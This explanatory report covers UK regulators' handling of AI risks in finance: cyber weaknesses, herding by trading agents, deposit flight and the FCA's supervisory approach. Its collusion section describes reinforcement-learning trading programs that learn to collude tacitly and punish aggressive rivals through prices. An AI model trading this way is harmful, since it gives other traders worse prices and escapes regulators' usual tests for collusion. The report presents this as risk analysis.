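Firms may use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but the regulators pointed out that an advanced AI system can give different results each time. A bank that scans a payment system once and finds nothing may therefore still have missed something. Running the scan several times and having a person check the findings would both help.

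Many firms may have started on this work. Financial News reported that, in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of respondents said patching and managing flaws had gained the most management attention because of the newest AI models. In the same survey, 88% expected these models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their own risks within two years. That figure includes moderate ratings, so it does not show greater alarm than the 80% who rated the future threat as high or severe.

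An FCA review found that the new models were exposing firms' weaknesses in basic security work, such as fixing flaws, controlling who has access to systems and knowing which systems depend on each other. A bank with an incomplete list of its software can't patch all of it, no matter how much attention it gives security or how good its AI tools are.

### How trading agents could turn a dip into a slump

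The FPC's main worry about AI agents in financial markets is herding, in which many participants make the same trade at once and amplify price moves. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026).

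In this hypothetical example, ten agents manage ten funds that all hold shares in one company, priced at £100. Every £100 million of net sales lowers the price by 50p. Each fund has told its agent to sell another £100 million of shares if the price falls by at least 4%. A news report then suggests that the company's profits will disappoint.

| | Agents judge the news differently | Agents judge it alike |
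|---|---|---|
| First reaction | Six sell and four buy, £100 million each | All ten sell £100 million each |
| Net sales | £200 million | £1 billion |
| Price | £99 | £95 |
| Agents that reach the 4% limit | None | Ten |
| Further sales | None | £1 billion |
| Final price | £99 | £90 |

The same news causes a fall of 1% in one case and 10% in the other, though no agent malfunctions in either. According to Business Quarter, the FPC said in November that such effects could arise even if each system worked as intended.

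Half of the larger fall comes from the common 4% limit, so varying the limits would be another remedy besides giving the agents different models. If five of the funds set their limit at 8%, only the other five agents would sell again after the first £1 billion of sales. The price would stop at £92.50, a fall of 7.5%, which is too small to trigger the 8% limits.

The example leaves out things that can slow a fall in real markets. Investors may buy when shares look cheap, and exchanges can halt trading after a sharp drop. But buyers may also withdraw in a crisis, and then each sale lowers the price by more.

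Human traders also herd. The Bank of England says hedge funds amplified moves in UK government bond yields during the most volatile period after conflict broke out in the Middle East in 2026, as they cut positions they had built with borrowed money. AI could speed up such episodes, and could make them more common if rival firms rent the same model. It could also make them rarer if firms gave their agents different goals, data and limits. The risk of herding therefore depends on how firms set up their agents as well as how many they use.

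### How trading programs can learn to collude

Trading programs could also harm markets by competing too little. Suppose two programs both correctly estimate that a share priced at £100 is worth £112. Each can buy 150,000 or 200,000 shares, and the price rises by £2 for every 100,000 shares they buy in total. For simplicity, both pay the final price.

| Purchases | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
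| Both buy 150,000 | £106 | £900,000 each |
| One buys 200,000 and the other 150,000 | £107 | £1,000,000 and £750,000 |
| Both buy 200,000 | £108 | £800,000 each |

In a single round, each program earns more by buying 200,000, whatever the other does. So both buy 200,000 and earn £800,000 each, although each would earn more if both held back.

Over many rounds, a program can learn to respond to the price. If the price is £107 instead of the expected £106, the other program must have bought more. The first program can then buy 200,000 shares in each of the next three rounds. The other program gained an extra £100,000 by buying more, but it earns £100,000 less in each of those three rounds, leaving it £200,000 worse off. After enough trial and error, both programs may settle on buying 150,000 shares without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

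The best-known evidence that this can happen in financial markets is a simulation by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, economists at the Wharton School, and Yan Ji. They started from a standard economic model in which some traders have private information about an asset's value, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price. They then replaced the informed traders with reinforcement learning programs. Each program kept a score for every trade it could make in a given situation and updated the score based on the profit that followed.

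The programs learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and earned more than competitive profits. Prices therefore reflected less of the programs' information, as in the example, where the price stops at £106 instead of £108. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) described this as price manipulation that emerges gradually as the programs react to each other.

The simulation produced this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, the programs used price-based punishment much like that in the example. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could no longer tell from the price which of them had traded aggressively, but they still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive trade that lost money through bad luck got a low score, so the programs stopped trying it, even if it would have been profitable on average. Because they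 all learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

The second finding matters for regulators because they usually look for an agreement or an intention when they investigate collusion. Programs with a shared learning flaw have neither, but other traders still get worse prices.

The study shows that collusion without communication is possible, but not how common it is. The simulated programs faced the same kind of market over very many rounds, while real markets change and new competitors arrive. The programs were also much simpler than agents that run on language models, which have knowledge from their training and may behave differently. Firms can use reinforcement learning in real trading, but the simulation doesn't show that any firm has colluded.

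### The FPC's view of agents in markets and payments

FPC members take both dangers seriously. One member, Jonathan Hall, said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price much.

In July, the Bank of England said that trading firms used AI with greater autonomy mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. But if agents start to beat older models in tests, firms may rely on them more directly. The committee also asked whether regulators could see what many agents were doing together and intervene in time.

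In payments, the danger is that AI agents could move money out of a bank very quickly. Suppose a bank has £20 billion of deposits and £3 billion of ready cash, and its customers' AI agents control a fifth of the deposits. If a rumour leads all the agents to move that money within an hour, £4 billion leaves and the bank is £1 billion short until it can sell assets or borrow. Customers acting on their own might have taken days, giving the bank and its regulators time to respond. In November the FPC warned that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments.

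Payments are also harder to reverse than to make. AI systems can respond differently to the same instruction, while a payment system must produce the same clear and legally certain outcome every time. If an agent sends £50,000 to the wrong company, someone has to bear the loss until the money comes back. The FPC said in November that liability and compensation were unresolved.

The Bank is studying herding with scenario tests and simulations. Breeden said in April that the tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs in times of stress, according to Insurance Journal. The Bank is also working on Project Logos with the London centre of the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. In the project, agents that run on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, and the central banks watch how they behave.

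Such a simulation lets researchers run experiments they could not run on a real market. For example, they could give all the agents the same model, then several different ones, and compare how far prices fall after the same bad news. But researchers choose the agents' instructions, and a real fund's secret instructions may lead to different trades. The simulation is therefore more reliable for showing how herding might start than for predicting the size of a crash.

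Breeden also said that agents might need tighter regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The survey suggests that this danger lies mostly in the future, since at most 9% of firms expected to use agents for trades within a year, and at most 9% for payments. The FPC agreed in November that firms still made limited use of agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system.

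The cyber and supplier risks exist now, even at firms that have no AI agents. An attacker can use AI against a small building society that uses none, and a cloud failure can stop ordinary payments. Patching and tested supplier exit plans are therefore more urgent than limits on trading agents.

The 9% is a poor measure of market risk because two very large funds could move prices more than nine small firms. Many of the funds that trade in UK markets are based abroad and may not have answered the survey. Firms also described their plans only up to summer 2027. Recent editions have appeared every two years, so if the next one comes in 2028, trading agents could become common before the survey records them.

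## What are the regulators doing, and is it enough?

The Bank of England and the FCA are handling these risks mainly with rules they wrote before firms used AI agents. In late 2025 the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that its approach was technology-neutral, principles-based and focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*.

An outcome-based rule sets the result a firm must achieve and leaves the method to the firm. Under the Consumer Duty, a lender must avoid causing foreseeable harm, whether a person or a language model assesses the application. A rule written for AI might instead require the lender to test every machine learning model for bias once a quarter. That rule would be easier to follow and check. But a lender could avoid it by choosing a model outside the definition, and quarterly testing is too infrequent for a model that its supplier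 updates every week.

### Why the regulators prefer existing rules

One reason is how quickly AI is developing. Developers released more than 20 leading models between late 2025 and July 2026, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), the full report of the Mills Review. A rule about a particular kind of model could be out of date before it took effect.

The regulators also point out that firms have not asked for new rules. In a letter to the Treasury Committee of 1 April 2026, the Bank of England said that many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper saw no regulatory barriers to safe AI. In late 2025 the Bank and the PRA held three roundtables, one for newer "challenger" banks and larger banks focused on the UK, one for the most important global banks, and one for insurers. The Bank reported that the industry supported the PRA's existing framework. The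 Mills Review, which received 140 written submissions, similarly concluded that respondents wanted clarity about the rules rather than different rules.

Firms know whether the rules stop them from using AI, but they are less reliable judges of whether the rules protect customers. They would pay for new requirements, while much of the benefit would go to other people. The roundtables also included only PRA-regulated firms, so the thousands of small brokers and advisers regulated only by the FCA did not take part.

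Relying on existing rules also burdens firms, which have to work out which ones apply. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools. The industry disagrees about how much help it wants. According to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, some of the trade body's members wanted non-binding examples of how the rules apply, while others feared that these would become prescriptive rules.

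The European Union's AI Act sets specific duties for high-risk uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the UK has no comparable law.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. By early December, they had acted on three of the committee's main recommendations but had fully met at most one.

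| Recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| The FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 | The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October |
| The Bank and the FCA must run AI-specific stress tests | The Bank is simulating trading agents and plans a cyber and operational test with an AI scenario in 2027 |
| The Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026 | The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July, but no specialist AI developer |

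Whether the FCA has met the first recommendation depends on whether a set of examples counts as comprehensive guidance. The second recommendation was meant to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI, but simulating trading agents doesn't test whether a particular bank would survive such a shock.

None of these recommendations calls for an AI rulebook. The Committee and the regulators therefore disagree mainly about how quickly and firmly to act.

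In the Bank's reply, deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the phrase "wait and see". She cited the PRA's 2023 standard on model risk, its decision to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026, and the AI Consortium. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published an agreed way to divide security tasks between AI suppliers and financial firms. The FPC had found that firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the whole system, though it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

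Most of this work is watching, studying and consulting, so it only partly answers the Committee's charge. Waiting can be sensible while a risk is small and the evidence is thin, but only if the authorities can act quickly when the risk grows. Their record on critical third parties is not encouraging, since Parliament created the regime in 2023 and the Treasury made the first designations three years later. Agents were too new for the 2024 survey, but two years later 80% of full respondents used them. If trading agents spread as fast, a measure that takes three years would come too late.

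Guidance is quicker than legislation. The FCA published its examples nine months after the Committee asked for guidance, and it can revise them without a new law.

### The Mills Review and the limits of the FCA's remit

Breeden's April letter left open whether AI would need "further action or guardrails". Her warning in June that AI agents might need tighter regulation was therefore less of a change than it may seem.

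The Mills Review followed on 6 July. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) noted that it came after MPs' criticism of the regulators, but Sheldon Mills had started work in late 2025, before the Committee reported. He found the overall framework sound and made seven recommendations to the FCA:

- Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need the FCA's authorisation and those that don't.
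- Strengthen coordination and oversight across the whole system.
- Monitor the move to more autonomous AI and adapt the rules to it.
- Expand the AI Lab, where the FCA helps firms develop and test AI.
- Lay the foundations for customers to use agents in their finances.
- Use AI in the FCA's own supervision.
- Develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage their money.

Outcome-based rules protect customers only when a regulated firm serves them, so it matters which AI tools fall within the FCA's remit. The FCA says general-purpose chatbots are outside it, whereas a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. Yet about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, according to Mills. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that in an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers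 in April, only 40% correctly answered that someone with a complaint about a chatbot's investment advice would have no formal route to redress.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they can withdraw their whole pension tax-free. If a regulated adviser had made the same mistake, the client could complain and might receive compensation, but the chatbot's user probably can't. An AI rulebook for financial firms would not help them either, because the chatbot's developer is not a financial firm. Parliament sets the perimeter of FCA regulation, so the FCA cannot extend it to cover the developer on its own.

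According to A&O Shearman, the FCA was due to examine the regulatory perimeter within three to six months of the review, which means by early January 2027. In the meantime, the FCA has asked AI providers for clear disclaimers. These could correct some misunderstandings, but they don't give anyone a right to compensation.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

By October the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes. On the 19th it published the examples, drawn from supervision, talks with industry and the AI Lab. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

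Three of the practices are testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. A hypothetical lender could apply them as follows:

- **Testing across groups.** The lender's model is right about 95% of applicants overall but only 80% of self-employed ones. They make up a tenth of applicants, and the model is right about almost 97% of everyone else, so the average hides the problem. The lender finds it only by testing the groups separately.
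- **Assigning responsibility.** The IT department assumes that the lending team checks the model's decisions, and the lending team assumes that the supplier does. The lender names one manager who must check them and may switch the model off.
- **Preparing for disruption.** The supplier's service fails on a Friday afternoon. The lender has already decided which applications are urgent and has trained enough staff to assess those by hand.

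The examples add no new requirements, but they could affect how the FCA enforces its existing rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm, and a published warning makes harm easier to foresee. A lender that never tested its model on self-employed applicants would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a problem. Some TheCityUK members therefore have some reason to fear that the examples will come to be treated as rules.

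### An "agentic regulator"

The FCA also plans to become an "agentic regulator". It wants to use AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse what firms are doing and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Mills argued that regulators need these tools to find patterns across firms that no single firm can see.

For example, suppose forty lenders each receive about 20 complaints a month from people they refused. A faulty model that they all rent adds three complaints a month at each lender. None of them would notice, because each would get 23 or more complaints in over a quarter of months by chance alone. But the combined total rises from 800 to 920, which would almost never happen by chance. A regulator that saw all the complaints together could spot the fault within a month.

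This would work only if firms reported complaints often and in the same format. Staff would also have to investigate any rise in complaints, since a recession could raise them everywhere without any faulty model. If the FCA ran 1,000 comparisons a month, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would get about ten false alarms. It would also need to check its own AI after launch, as it expects firms to do.

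Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes. These reports would help the FCA learn what goes wrong. The survey is a poor substitute for them because it mainly records how firms use and control AI, rather than actual failures.

### New steps in November

In mid-November the FCA (2026) launched a platform of real-world examples of AI in financial services, meant to help firms identify trends and opportunities. It complements the survey, because a small insurer may learn more from how another insurer set up a claims assistant than from the percentage of insurers that have one. But a collection of examples can't show how often such projects fail, and firms are usually more willing to publicise successes than failures.

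A few days later the FCA set out what it expects of firms and technology companies that offer AI agents. Regulated firms must understand how much autonomy their agents have, what risks this creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. They should also prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank would need to recognise that it is dealing with an agent, know what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and decide whether to accept its payment instructions. These questions led large American banks to restrict outside agents in October.

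Technology companies must check whether their agents do anything that needs authorisation, such as giving financial advice or providing payment services. A new feature can change the answer. An app that only displays account balances may not need permission to give advice, but it might need it once it starts recommending investments. Separate guidance tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits they set in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

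By the end of the month, the FCA had also outlined good and poor practice for AI agents and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint", in which firms, technology companies and policymakers will work on how to fit agents into the UK market.

### Will enforcement follow?

Lawyers warn that the FCA is about to crack down on AI failings it has found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Latham & Watkins also expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI systems with the FCA's examples.

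These are predictions, and law firms earn money by preparing clients for enforcement. But outcome-based rules depend on enforcement more than detailed rules do. A firm can read a detailed rule and know what it must do, but if the rule is broad, such as the duty to avoid foreseeable harm, the firm learns what counts as a breach partly from cases in which the regulator penalises someone. If the FCA never brings a case over AI, cautious firms may do more than necessary and careless ones may do very little.

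### Both positions against the survey

The regulators have no AI rulebook, and they can cite the survey in defence of that approach. Of the full respondents, 94% have AI policies and only 2% have broadly autonomous agents. The share of systems that firms rate as highly material has also fallen to about 7%, so most AI in the sector does work that firms consider less important.

These figures don't show that the rules caused the caution. A bank has its own reasons to stop an agent from sending money to the wrong account, and it might be just as careful under weaker rules. The figures come from a period in which autonomous agents have done little to test the rules.

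The weak checks after launch are harder for the regulators to explain. Only about half of firms have live monitoring, and fewer than half have an incident playbook, although the Consumer Duty already requires firms to monitor customers' outcomes. Some firms without live monitoring may track outcomes in other ways, for example through complaints about all their loans, and some may have only minor AI systems. The rest may be breaking the existing rules, in which case the regulators need to enforce those rules before they write new ones.

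Critics of the current approach have to explain why AI-specific rules would work better. The checks that nearly all firms have adopted are policies and pre-launch reviews, so a long AI rulebook could produce more documents and little extra monitoring. Firms' AI systems also have little autonomy, so a new rule about autonomous agents would today apply to about two of the 105 firms.

Reliance on suppliers creates a problem for both firms and regulators. The regulators hold firms responsible for the AI they buy, but only 24% of respondents report deep knowledge of suppliers' systems. A building society can't examine a model if its developer refuses to share the details, so new or stricter rules for financial firms would not solve the problem. Duties for suppliers might, and the regulators can already impose some under the critical third parties regime, but only on resilience.

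A narrow requirement would fit this evidence better than a full rulebook or guidance alone. The regulators could require live monitoring for every highly material system that affects customers. At the survey's average rate, a firm with 50 systems would have three or four highly material ones, and not all of those would affect customers, so the cost would be modest. The main weakness is that firms rate their own systems and could avoid the requirement by rating them lower. Supervisors would have to check a sample.

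The survey can't show whether the regulators are doing enough, because the published shares of firms don't show which systems go unmonitored. The current approach looks adequate if those systems are mostly tools for drafting emails, but not if half of the systems that decide on loans have no live monitoring.

### Is a survey every two years enough?

The Bank says the survey provides "crucial ongoing insight" into how firms use AI. The FPC relies on such monitoring to see whether risks to the whole system are developing and to judge how strongly to intervene. The PRA also discusses AI in its regular talks with the firms it supervises, where officials can ask about the weaknesses the survey found.

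The Bank's letter gives no figure that would trigger action. The regulators could, for example, commit to reviewing the rules on trading agents once 10% of trading firms use such agents. Setting a threshold in advance would make it harder to keep putting off a decision. But firms might answer the survey less frankly if they knew that reaching the threshold could lead to new rules.

Two years is a long time between surveys. If the next edition follows the same timetable, the July 2026 figures will be 27 months old when new ones appear in October 2028.

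The regulators have other sources between surveys. The Bank intended to repeat its roundtables during 2026. It also meets traders and investors, including some from firms it doesn't regulate, to learn how they use AI. These conversations can reveal a new practice early, but not how many firms have adopted it.

A short annual questionnaire would fill the gap. The regulators could ask the same hundred or so firms each year about their agents' autonomy, live monitoring and exit plans, and leave the other questions for the full survey. With the same firms answering, a rise in the figures could not come from a change in respondents. More firms might also finish a shorter form, since nearly half of the 2026 respondents did not finish the full one.
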